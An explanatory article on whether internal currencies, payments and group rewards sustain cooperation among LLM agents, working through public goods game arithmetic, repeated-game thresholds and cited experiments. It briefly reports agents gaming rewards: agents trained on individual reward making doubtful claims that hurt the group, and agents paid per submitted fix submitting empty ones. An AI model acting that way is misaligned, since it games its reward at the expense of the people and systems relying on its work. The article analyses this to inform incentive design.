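# Whether internal currencies, lending and group rewards sustain cooperation among AI agents

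## What an internal economy of AI agents is, and the problem it is meant to solve

An internal economy of AI agents is a set of rules under which the agents in one system earn, hold and spend a currency usable only in that system. An agent is an AI system that chooses its own actions over many steps. Most of the agents in the research run on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. A developer may run five or a hundred of them together.

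The agents in an internal economy share limited resources, such as computing time and access to tools, and depend on one another for information and finished work. A developer can put one program in charge of coordinating them, but that program then has to plan every step and work out which agent deserves credit for what. Alternatively, the agents can coordinate through prices. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pays a second robot, closer to the job, for the time and energy to do a task on its behalf. In another example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment, which it later spends on a request that matters more to its own user. The paper also gives a reason to use a separate currency instead of dollars. Agents trade faster than people can supervise, and a separate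 currency would partly insulate the human economy from a crash among agents.

Those are thought experiments, but Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a working market in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. An agent buys a half-finished task at auction, works on it and sells it to the next agent. Each agent bears its own computing costs and loses money if it adds nothing that the next buyer will pay for, so the sales replace the accounting that a central controller would otherwise have to do.

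### The terms

An internal currency is a unit of account that agents can earn, hold and spend only inside their own system, and a coin is one unit of it. It need not look like money. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026), the currency is called energy. Agents pay energy for every token they write (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one). Larger models pay more, from 30 units per thousand tokens for the smallest to 45 for the largest. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on the question's difficulty. An agent stops working when its energy reaches zero.

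A loan is a transfer that the borrower has to repay by a set time, and interest is the extra coins the borrower pays for the loan. A donation is a transfer for which the giver gets nothing in return. In the Energy Society, only a donation can restart an agent that has run out of energy. A group reward is a payment that depends on what the group achieves and that its members divide. People often confuse it with a shared objective, which is an instruction to maximise the group's total and doesn't require any payment.

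### The public goods game

Why would agents need paying at all? Economists study the question with the public goods game. A public good benefits every member of a group, whoever paid for it. Each of N agents starts with an endowment e and puts some part of it, c, into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by a factor r and divide the result equally, so that agent i ends the round with

payoff of i = e − cᵢ + (r/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

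An agent that contributes one unit to the pool gets back r/N, the marginal return. When r is less than N, this is less than the agent put in, so an agent that looks only at its own payoff does best to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. When r is greater than 1, each unit contributed still raises the group's total. The dilemma therefore exists only when r is between 1 and N. If r is below 1, contributions shrink the group's total and nobody should make them, and if r is above N, each agent gains from its own contribution.

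Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven language-model agents 20 units each per round and set r at 1.6. If all seven put everything into one pool, each ends with 32 units from this part of the game instead of 20. If one member of the pool keeps its 20 units while the other six put in everything, it ends with about 47. The incentive to keep units can be much weaker. The three-agent game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used factors of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. All three produce a dilemma, but a contributor loses 63% of what it puts in at 1.1 and only about 3% at 2.9.

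Suppose five agents share a project, and one finds a fault in a tool they all use and can write up a fix. The helper gives up 3 units to do the work, which adds 10 units to an output that all five share equally. The helper gets back 2 units and so loses 1, while the other four gain 2 each, leaving the group 7 units better off. In the formula, the contribution is 3, r is 10/3 and the marginal return is 2/3.

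| Other agents that help | Payoff to an agent that helps | Payoff to an agent that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |

In every row, an agent gets 1 more by not helping. If all five agents therefore choose not to help, each ends with 0 instead of the 7 it could have had. These figures are for a single round and would change with repeated meetings or a different group size. The basic case for an internal economy is that a reward worth slightly more than 1 unit to the helper would tip the decision, and the other four agents could easily provide it out of what they gain.

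An agent may help others because it is paid to, or because it gives some weight to the group's payoff. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that values both its own payoff and the team's as maximizing a weighted sum, with weight α on its own payoff and 1 − α on the team's. The helpful act lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the team's by 7, so the sum is −1 × α + 7 × (1 − α), which is positive whenever α is below seven eighths. An agent that puts more than an eighth of its weight on the team's payoff will therefore help for free, and a developer doesn't need to pay it to do so.

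### Three ways a payoff can reach an agent

This arithmetic assumes that the agent acts on the payoff. A language model does not pursue a higher balance merely because a program records one for it. Payments can change behaviour only if the agents have been trained or selected on them, if the prompt tells the agents to pursue them, or if the model already tends to respond to a balance when it sees one. Studies of agent economies use all three, often without specifying which one makes the payments effective.

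Training is the most direct way to make agents respond to a payoff, but they will also respond to a badly chosen one. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), groups of four copies of a small language model searched shared documents for statements that contradict each other. The model was then trained in several ways, one of which rewarded each agent for its own success. Under that reward, the share of reported contradictions that were real fell from 33% to 12%. The group's F1 score, which combines that share with the share of true contradictions found, fell from 10.5 to 7.7. With eight agents, it nearly halved. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* explains this as a public goods problem, in which an agent may gain a point by making a doubtful claim while the error hurts the whole group.

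The training can leave the language model unchanged. Gemp and colleagues froze theirs and trained only a small network that sets each agent's bids, so profit changed what an agent offered for a task but not how it did the task. Selection can also work without any training. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi, Su and colleagues, every agent runs on the same frozen model, and agents that go bankrupt leave the population.

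A developer can state the agents' goal in a prompt. Hansen and colleagues ran the same energy economy under two different instructions. No agent donated anything in the five baseline runs, where each was told to maximise its own energy. When the instruction was to maximise the total energy of all agents, one of the five spent 29% of its actions on donations. Prices and rewards were the same in both versions, so the instruction produced the donations. The models were small and ran for 30 rounds, and the 29% may not carry over to other models, but the difference from zero is hard to attribute to chance.

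Often the developer does neither and only shows the agents a balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of their prompts and supplied only the rules, past choices and payoffs. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 units, while those running on o1-mini contributed 5.4. (Agents could also choose a pool whose members reward and punish one another, so the figures do not measure unprompted generosity alone.) In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 agents with wallets and no stated money goal in a simulated Nepali town. They gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random, who still held 96.7% of it after 311 simulated hours. Changing the language model changed every outcome they measured. They detected no change in any economic outcome when they removed the agents' memory,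 though with only six matched pairs of runs they could have missed a modest one. How agents respond to a displayed balance therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer who relies on one has little idea in advance what a change in pay will do.

A balance can also limit what an agent can do without giving it a reason to help anyone. In the Energy Society, for example, an agent stops when its balance reaches zero, regardless of its prompt.

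In the example of the five agents and their faulty tool, the effect of paying for a fix can depend on the goal in the prompt. Suppose the developer rewards each fix with 2 coins taken from the other agents' balances. If the prompt tells agents to maximise the project's output, the fix was already worth making and the payment only moves coins between them. If it tells them to maximise their own coins, the payment may be a very effective way to get fixes made, but the agents have no reason to care whether the fixes are any good. If the prompt gives no goal, the result depends on the model.

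### Free-riding and failed coordination

An agent free-rides when it gains by taking a share of what the group produces without contributing its own share. Groups also fail through poor coordination, which benefits nobody. The agents would all be better off trading or helping each other, but nobody asks, or two of them do the same job, or their offers don't match. The two problems look alike from outside because both lower output. Higher pay is a sensible response to free-riding but may do nothing for failed coordination.

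Some failures of cooperation occur even when there is no common pool to exploit. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post prices and a sensible trade leaves both sides better off. Prices settled more slowly than in markets of human traders, or never settled, and the agents missed more of the possible gains than humans did. In the town that Regmi and colleagues simulated, 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform capped the number of conversations, and the agents kept sending them. Paying the agents would not have fixed this. A shared objective does not remove the problem either. Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise total energy, but the agents still picked the same job as one another about 9 times per run, and so had to split any reward.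 Without a discussion before each choice, this happened 21 times per run.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to measure unwillingness to cooperate separately from inability. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and the prompt told them all to maximise the system's total revenue. A simple scripted policy finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that and OpenAI's o3 reached 17%. Yadav and colleagues then used software to automate one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 rose to 95%, so it could evidently ask for pieces and finish tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. Gemini-2.5-Flash showed the opposite pattern, reaching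 86% when it only had to answer requests and 26% when it had to make them.

This is not strictly free-riding, because an agent that withheld information gained nothing by it. A small bonus for each truthful answer helped the models that withheld, while explicit step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of those that could not organise themselves. The models date from 2025, so their ranking is of little use now. The smaller o3-mini reached 50% in the ordinary runs, where it answered 95% of requests, but only 17% when the software did the asking. Automating one side seems to have changed how the model behaved on the other, so the method separates unwilling models from unable ones less cleanly than it appears to. The test is still worth running before anyone designs a payment.

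### What "sustained" means

Cooperation is sustained if contributions stay above a stated level to the end of a long run and recover after a shock. Researchers need to set the level, the length of the run and the shock before the run starts, because otherwise almost any result can count as sustained cooperation.

To measure the level of cooperation, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a high contributor if it gives at least 75% of its endowment and as a free-rider if it gives 25% or less. Cut-offs for individual agents are useful because an average of 50% can mean that every agent gives half, or that half the agents give everything and the rest give nothing. If the five agents each have one chance to help per round and take 75% of those chances, the group gains about 26 units per round out of a possible 35.

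Most studies are too short. Over 15 rounds, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw some models hold steady, some fluctuate and some decline, differences that a test of three or four rounds could easily have missed. Regmi and colleagues found a similar problem with wealth. After two simulated weeks, the ranking of agents from rich to poor had hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the starting order), but the correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26. A two-week study would have made the ranking look stable when it wasn't, though the 26-week figure comes from a single run and none of these figures measures cooperation.

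The shock can be a new agent that never helps, a sudden loss of coins or a jump in the price of computing. A group passes if its contributions return to the stated level within the number of rounds the developer set beforehand.

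## Predicting whether agents will contribute without payment

In a single round of the running example, each of the five agents does 1 unit better by not helping. But agents on a shared project usually meet many times, and if one refuses to help today, the others may refuse tomorrow. If that risk keeps everyone contributing, the developer doesn't need a currency. Game theory gives a condition for when the risk can be enough. The condition predicts the behavior of language models rather poorly, but it is easy to calculate and shows which facts about a group matter.

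### When the same agents meet again

Let δ be the continuation probability, the probability after each round that the same agents will play another. Suppose every agent contributes its whole endowment each round until some agent defects (holds back its contribution), and then never contributes again. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. For simplicity, let each agent's endowment be 1 unit and let m be the marginal return, r/N.

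If everyone contributes, each agent ends every round with r units. An agent that defects ends that round with 1 + r − m, because it keeps its own unit and loses only the m that this unit would have returned to it. From then on nobody contributes, and it ends each round with 1. A payoff of x in every round, for as long as the game lasts, has an expected value of x/(1 − δ). Contributing is therefore at least as good as defecting when

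r/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 + r − m) + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (1 − m)/(r − m)

The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by defecting once. The bottom is that gain plus r − 1, the amount it loses in each later round. In the example, a defector gets 8 units instead of 7 and then loses 7 units in every later round, so δ must be at least 1/(1 + 7), or 0.125. If twenty agents share the same 10 units, each gets only 0.5 from a helpful act. Full cooperation still gives each of them 7 units, but an agent now gains 2.5 by defecting, so δ must be at least 2.5/9.5, or about 0.26. Both thresholds are very low, since a group with δ at 0.26 would play fewer than 1.4 rounds on average.

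The same fraction is the weight an agent must put on the team's payoff to help in a single round with no threat, which is why one eighth came up earlier. With twenty agents, this weight rises to about 26%.

The thresholds are low partly because the calculation assumes that the other agents see a defection before the next round. If they need three rounds to notice, the defector collects 8 units three times before cooperation ends, and the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/8, so the threshold is 0.5. With twenty agents it is about 0.64. Defection is hard to detect in the example because an agent that finds a fault and says nothing leaves no trace of having found it.

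Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which round is the last. Defection in the last round can't be punished later, so a payoff-seeking agent defects. Because all the agents can predict this, the threat of punishment also disappears from the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. In theory, a developer who tells the agents that the project has 30 rounds removes their reason to cooperate in any of them.

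The threat has to be credible too. Once everyone has stopped helping, an agent that helps alone loses 1 unit each time, so no agent gains by resuming alone. But the group forgoes 35 units per round, and all five agents would gain by agreeing to start again. An agent that expects them to do so has less to fear from defecting. Mistakes are probably the bigger practical worry. If each of the five agents fails to help by accident once in a hundred rounds, the first accident comes after about 20 rounds on average, and under a grim trigger it ends cooperation for good. A milder rule, under which everyone stops for one round and then resumes, needs δ to be at least 1/7, or about 0.14, which in this example is only slightly higher than the grim trigger requires.

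Even when all these conditions hold, "no one contributes" is also an equilibrium at any value of δ. If the other four agents never help, an agent loses 1 unit each time it helps and doesn't change what they do. Passing the test therefore shows that payoff-seeking agents can sustain full contribution, but not that a group will reach it. Failing the test is more informative, because it means that no threat to stop contributing could sustain full contribution among such agents.

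### Olson's argument about large groups

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, makes the best-known case against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. Olson argued that in a large group, each member receives a small fraction of the benefit of its own contribution, no member gains enough to justify providing a public good alone, and organising everyone takes more effort. Large groups will therefore provide too little of the good unless they offer "selective incentives", his term for rewards reserved for contributors or penalties for everyone else. His examples included professional associations that attract members with services such as insurance and journals, while their lobbying benefits the whole profession.

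The running example fits the argument. If two or three agents split the 10 units, each gets back more than the 3 units it spends, so it helps without threat or reward. With four agents, the share falls to 2.5 units and an agent loses by helping. Olson also noticed that unequal groups behave differently. If one of the five agents relies heavily on the faulty tool and receives 4 of the 10 units, it gains by writing the fix itself, and the other four get their shares without contributing.

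When a group grows in this way, each contributor gets back a smaller share, but a group can also grow without reducing that share. A pool of computing time has to be split among the agents that use it, whereas a repaired tool may work just as well for the twentieth agent as for the fifth. If every fix is worth 2 units to each agent regardless of group size, the threshold falls as the group grows.

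| Agents | Lowest δ if a fix is worth 10 units in total | Lowest δ if a fix is worth 2 units to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

R. Mark Isaac and James Walker separated the effect of group size from that of marginal return in experiments with people, published in 1988. They used groups of four and ten, with marginal returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Going from a group of four at 0.75 to a group of ten at 0.3 keeps the multiplier at 3, as in Olson's case, and the larger group contributed less. When Isaac and Walker held the marginal return constant, the larger group did not contribute less. In 1994, they and Arlington Williams extended the work to groups of 40 and 100. At a marginal return of 0.3, these groups contributed more than groups of four and ten did, and at 0.75 size made little difference.

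This seriously weakens the claim that group size itself reduces contributions, although many of the large-group sessions gave students course credit instead of cash, so the incentives weren't quite the same. The repeated-game condition does at least predict the right direction, since at a marginal return of 0.3 the threshold is 0.78 for four people and 0.02 for a hundred. But strictly speaking, a known last round should have reduced contributions to zero in every group. People instead typically start by giving about half of their endowment and fall to about 15% by the tenth round, according to the benchmarks in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026).

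Most of the evidence on large groups of language models comes from Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a 20-round public goods game, under either a "Selfish" or a "Collective" instruction, and then turn each strategy into code. A simulated population of 512 users ran these programs and tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. The population settled at 65% of the possible gains from cooperation when it played in groups of four, but at only 4% in groups of 64.

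Olson would have expected that, but the multiplier was 2 in both cases, so the marginal return fell from 0.5 to 0.03 as the group grew, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of return. The repeated-game threshold rises only from 0.33 to 0.49, which seems too small a change to explain the collapse. Willis and colleagues suggest a different cause. If half the population has the Collective instruction, about one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of such agents, do very well and attract imitators, but practically no group of 64 will. This is a warning for developers who keep the highest-scoring agents and discard the rest, but it is less relevant to a group whose members are never replaced.

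### Three agents and three multipliers

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* tests the incentives more directly, because it keeps the group at three agents and changes only the multiplier. In each of ten rounds, an agent either puts 10 units into the pool or keeps them. The thresholds differ widely.

| Multiplier r | Marginal return m | Lowest δ for full contribution |
|---|---|---|
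| 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The prompt gave the number of rounds and told each agent to maximise its own payoff, so strict theory predicts no contributions at any multiplier, and the thresholds can only suggest which multipliers should produce more cooperation. Cooperation rose with the multiplier in most rounds, for all three models and in both English and Vietnamese. It started at roughly 40 to 60% and declined until, by the last rounds, the agents were mostly keeping their units. Theory correctly predicted that cooperation would rise with the multiplier and fall over the rounds, but it got the starting level wrong. The averages rest on only six to ten runs per model.

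The prompt mattered at least as much as the payoffs. When the prompt described the agents as selfish, cooperation was between zero and about 2%. When it described them as cooperative, cooperation was up to 29 percentage points higher in English than in Vietnamese. GPT-4o was the most sensitive to language, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. The repeated-game condition does not account for the language of the instructions.

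The paper also tested whether the size of the numbers matters, by multiplying every payoff in a two-player prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate) by 0.1 or by 10. This should have no effect, because the thresholds are ratios of payoffs and stay the same. However, GPT-4o became more selfish as the numbers shrank, and Mistral Large became more selfish as they grew. A developer who replaces every coin with ten worth a tenth as much may therefore change the agents' behaviour, even though the incentives are the same.

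### Reasoning models, rewards and punishment

A higher multiplier did not always raise contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated their seven-agent game, which originally used a multiplier of 1.6, with multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5. If all seven agents share a pool, the threshold falls from 0.81 at the lowest multiplier to 0.30 at the highest, which makes contributing much easier to sustain. Llama-3.3-70B gave between 18.7 and 18.8 of its 20 units in all three versions. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 4.0 units at 1.2, 5.4 at 1.6 and only 1.4 at 2.5. The two new versions were run only once each, so the drop at 2.5 may be noise, but the results show no sign of the increase that theory would suggest.

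The study's main result was a gap in free-riding between reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and conventional ones. By the study's 25% cut-off, agents running on o1-mini free-rode in 69% of cases and those on o1-preview in 51%. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B never did. The reasoning model o3-mini did not free-ride at its low and medium effort settings, where it gave about half of its endowment each round, whatever the others did. A friendlier prompt, which described the game as a community project, cut o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46% in a single run.

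The effect of reasoning on cooperation varies by model. The study can't show whether reasoning itself makes models selfish, because its reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differed from the others in much more than reasoning. Giving the same model different instructions is a cleaner test. Bin Tareaf did this with twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card, and found that asking Qwen3-8B to think step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found almost no difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version, which cooperated 26.5% of the time.

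Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a pool in which agents could spend 1 unit to reward or punish each other. A reward gave that unit to the recipient, while a punishment took 3 units from its target, destroying 4 in total. People in the experiment that the study copied gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every language model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The models' preference for rewards therefore lost the group fewer units.

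That result seems encouraging for anyone who plans to have agents pay each other, but it comes from agents that had both options. Bin Tareaf offered only punishment, in a four-agent game, and most models paid to punish in nearly every run. Punishment raises contributions among people, but here it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data to compare, in one case by 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishing also had the largest falls in contributions.

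### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now old, and later tests show no consistent rise or fall in cooperation since. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3. OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger and later GPT-5.4 reached 48.4%. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Even so, OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, so the developer is a weak basis for a forecast.

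The last round separated the models most clearly. Each game had ten rounds, and the models were told this in the prompt. Backward induction predicts that they would defect from the first round onward. Gemini 3 Pro instead cooperated in 87% of first rounds and stayed above 54% through round nine, then dropped to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when it had nothing to gain from it. GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% throughout, as backward induction predicts, but a model that defects regardless of the situation would produce the same result.

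Bin Tareaf's results give good reason to doubt that these figures carry over to a shared project. He ran the same models in the prisoner's dilemma and in a public goods game, and a developer who chose between two of them by their prisoner's dilemma scores would have picked the one that contributed less. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but contributed its whole endowment in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, but contributed 15% of its endowment in the first round of the public goods game and nothing in the last.

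His public goods game had four agents, ten rounds and a marginal return of 0.4, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Of the eleven models with complete results, eight made first-round contributions close to the human figure of about half, but none matched people in the last round. Seven contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Contributions from a simple program that copies how people respond to each other fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. Human experiments have led to the common expectation that unpaid cooperation starts well and then decays, but most of these models did not follow that pattern. Some of them were probably just repeating themselves, which makes the result less reassuring. Qwen3-8B contributed everything in every round, and in a bargaining game it accepted any offer, even when refusing paid four times as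 much.

The most direct test of the repeated-game condition is whether models respond to δ at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, in the same four-player game with a marginal return of 0.4. One version of the prompt announced a fixed number of rounds and another gave a continuation probability. The models cooperated more when the end was uncertain, as theory predicts. But they didn't change their level of cooperation when the prompt pointed out that the current round was the last. Teo infers that the models recognise the type of game and produce a level of cooperation associated with it, without reasoning from the current round. That fits the flat contributions he found, though it can't be true of every model, given Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in round ten.

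The way a prompt is written can also affect cooperation more than the incentives do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf listed the same two actions in the opposite order, and cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 40 for Llama-3.1. Few cosmetic changes like this had a clear effect (8 of 71 comparisons), but changes to the prompt's content, such as a self-interested persona, had one in 56 of 111. Similarly, in the strategies that Willis and colleagues collected, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated 67% of the time under the Collective instruction and 9% under the Selfish one, with identical payoffs.

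### Making a forecast

For the five agents, the calculation gives 0.125. If they are likely to work together for many rounds, don't know when the project ends and can see who skipped a fix, payoff-seeking agents could keep contributing fully without payment. If any of these conditions fails, the developer should expect such agents to defect eventually, unless a contract binds them.

The calculation can't predict what a particular model will do, so the developer has to run the agents unpaid, with the prompt, language and number of rounds they will have in use. A second run with the options in reverse order checks whether their order affects the result. In a third, a script that never helps replaces one of the agents. If the remaining four stop helping, their cooperation depended on what the others did, and one uncooperative agent could end it. If they keep helping, the group can withstand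 such an agent, but the script can keep taking its share without contributing.

If the five agents keep taking at least 75% of their chances to help, payment can't increase cooperation much. If they help much less often, free-riding is only one possible reason, since some models withhold help even when they lose nothing by giving it. The forecast also holds only while the agents run on the same model. A developer who relied on an old test when switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano would have replaced an agent that cooperated about half the time with one that almost never did.

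## Deciding what agents are paid for and who pays

When a trial run shows that the five agents rarely help without pay, the developer has to decide what earns coins, what costs coins and who pays. The developer must also decide what happens to an agent that runs out of coins, and whether anyone can exchange them for outside money. In the examples here, a coin is worth 1 unit of output to the agent that holds it.

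### What earns coins and what costs them

A developer can pay for an action, such as submitting a fix, or for a result, such as a fix that works. Actions are easier to count, but paying for them rewards a worthless fix as much as a useful one. If the developer pays 2 coins per submitted fix and a real fix takes work worth 1 coin, the agent comes out 1 coin ahead. An empty fix might take work worth only 0.2 coins, which would leave the agent 1.8 coins ahead. Raising the payment doesn't help, because both kinds of fix earn the same extra amount.

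Paying only for fixes that pass a test helps, even if the test is fairly poor. Let b be the payment and q the share of empty fixes that the test catches, and suppose that real fixes always pass. A real fix earns the agent b − 1 after costs, while an empty one earns it (1 − q) × b − 0.2 on average. The agent therefore earns more from real fixes when q × b is more than 0.8. The test has to catch over 40% of empty fixes if the payment is 2 coins, and over 20% if it is 4 coins.

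The developer can also leave the checking to other agents, by letting an agent earn coins only when another agent buys its work. A buyer that has to use the fix has a good reason to look at it first. (A marginal-contribution reward, equal to the output with the agent's work minus the output without it, measures usefulness more directly, but someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agent.)

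Most agent economies also charge for computing, which discourages pointless work but makes helping more expensive. If the developer adds a charge of 1 coin for the tokens that a fix requires, the helper's loss from an unpaid fix rises from 1 coin to 2. An agent can avoid the charge by doing nothing, so some systems add rent, a fixed fee that every agent pays to stay in the system.

### When another agent will pay

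Suppose the faulty tool belongs to a single agent, which would gain all 10 units from a fix that another agent can write for 3. Any price between 3 and 10 coins leaves both better off. At 5 coins, the helper gains 2 and the buyer gains 5. The developer doesn't need to set the price or know what the fix is worth.

Without a currency, the buyer would have to offer something that the helper wants. Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, tested how well language-model agents manage this. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. When the agents bartered in pairs, small groups did well, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner improved the results slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The agents never passed the IOUs around as money, even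 though the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible. Krishnan and Imas then set up an exchange where agents posted bids and offers in a common currency, and every trade succeeded.

Barter quickly gets harder as the number of agents grows. Two agents can swap only if each has what the other wants, and the number of possible pairs rises from 28 with eight agents to 66 with twelve. When agents trade through an exchange, each deals only with the exchange, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the eight-agent run, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

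The currency may not explain the whole result, since the exchange also gave the agents one place to trade. But the central planner did that too and achieved much less. A bigger reservation is that prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run, so the agents didn't have to work out what anything was worth. Agents in Struski and colleagues' double auctions did have to work this out, and they missed many of the possible gains.

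The experiment tests coordination but has no bearing on free-riding, because an agent could get the good it wanted only by giving up its own, and no agent could benefit from a good that another had paid for.

### When nobody will pay

If the fix instead repairs a tool that all five agents share, each gains 2 units. No agent will pay 3 coins for something worth 2 to it, so an agent that charges the full cost of its work will find no buyer.

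The helper could charge less, since anything over 1 coin covers its loss, and any of the other four could pay it 1.5 and still come out 0.5 ahead. But the three agents that didn't pay would gain 2 each, so every agent prefers to free-ride on another's payment, as it did on another's work. In larger groups, no single agent gains enough to cover the helper's loss. If seven agents share the 10 units, each gains about 1.43, while the helper is 1.57 short. With twenty agents, the helper is 2.5 short and each of the others gains only 0.5, so more than five of them would have to contribute.

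A currency therefore doesn't fund a public good by itself. Someone has to add a rule about who pays, and the developer can choose from several.

The simplest option is a levy. The developer takes 0.5 coins from each of the other four agents and gives the helper 2. The helper ends 1 ahead and the others 1.5 ahead each, which together make up the 7 units the fix is worth to the group. A developer who controls the balances can easily enforce this, but a levy doesn't show how much the agents value the fix, as a voluntary price would. Suppose an agent finds a fix that costs it 1 unit and adds only 0.5 to the output. With the 2-coin payment, it gains 1.1 by making the fix, while the other four lose 0.4 each and the group loses 0.5 overall. The developer would need to know roughly what each fix is worth before paying for it. Asking the agents may not work, because an agent that expects to pay according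 to its answer has a reason to understate the benefit.

Alternatively, the helper could lock the repaired tool and sell access. If it charges each agent 1 coin, it ends 3 ahead and each buyer gains 1. Payment stays voluntary, but an agent that doesn't buy misses out on 2 units of benefit, even though giving it access would leave nobody worse off.

Agents could also each pledge 0.5 coins on the condition that nobody pays unless all four do. An agent that refuses then saves 0.5 coins but loses a fix worth 2, so it should pledge if it expects the others to. With a hundred agents, one refusal or missed message would stop the project.

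The developer could pay for fixes with newly created coins, which charges no agent directly but adds to the money supply. It could also give one agent the whole output, which turns the public good into a private one. An agent that owned all 10 units would be willing to pay 3 for the fix. Several artificial economies, including Economy of Minds, are built on this kind of ownership.

### How coins move in Economy of Minds

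An agent in Economy of Minds consists of a bid, a balance and two prompts. One prompt describes the situations in which the agent should act, and the other contains instructions for what to do. For mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues started with planners that propose the next step, executors that carry it out and verifiers that check it.

1. Every agent sees the current state of the task and decides whether its wake-up condition holds.
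2. Of the agents that wake up, the one with the highest bid wins the right to act. A random draw settles ties.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. It then acts and keeps any reward that the task pays at that point.
4. The auctions continue until the task ends or no agent wakes up.
5. Every agent pays rent at regular intervals.
6. The system deletes agents whose balance has fallen below zero. It adds new ones by altering the prompts of rich agents or correcting the prompts of failed ones.

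A new agent bids slightly more than the highest competing bid in its first auction, so it wins that auction and the system can test it. Its bid never changes afterwards.

Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn, bidding 2, 5 and 8 coins, and the task pays 10 coins for a right answer.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Net if the answer is right | Net if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
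| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the executor | +3 | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 8 from the verifier | +3 | +3 |
| Verifier | 8 to the executor | 10 if the answer is right | +2 | −8 |

The planner never receives the reward directly. It earns 3 coins because the executor pays to take over where it stopped. When the answer is wrong, the planner and the executor still profit, even if the mistake was theirs, and the verifier bears the whole loss. The verifier needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. If it started with 20 coins, three wrong answers in a row would bankrupt it. The executor would then have to accept a lower bid or find no buyer, and the loss would shift to the earlier agents. A bad planner can therefore survive for some time on payments from agents that are going bankrupt.

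Rent removes agents that don't contribute. At 1 coin per task, an agent that starts with 20 coins and never wakes up is gone after 21 tasks.

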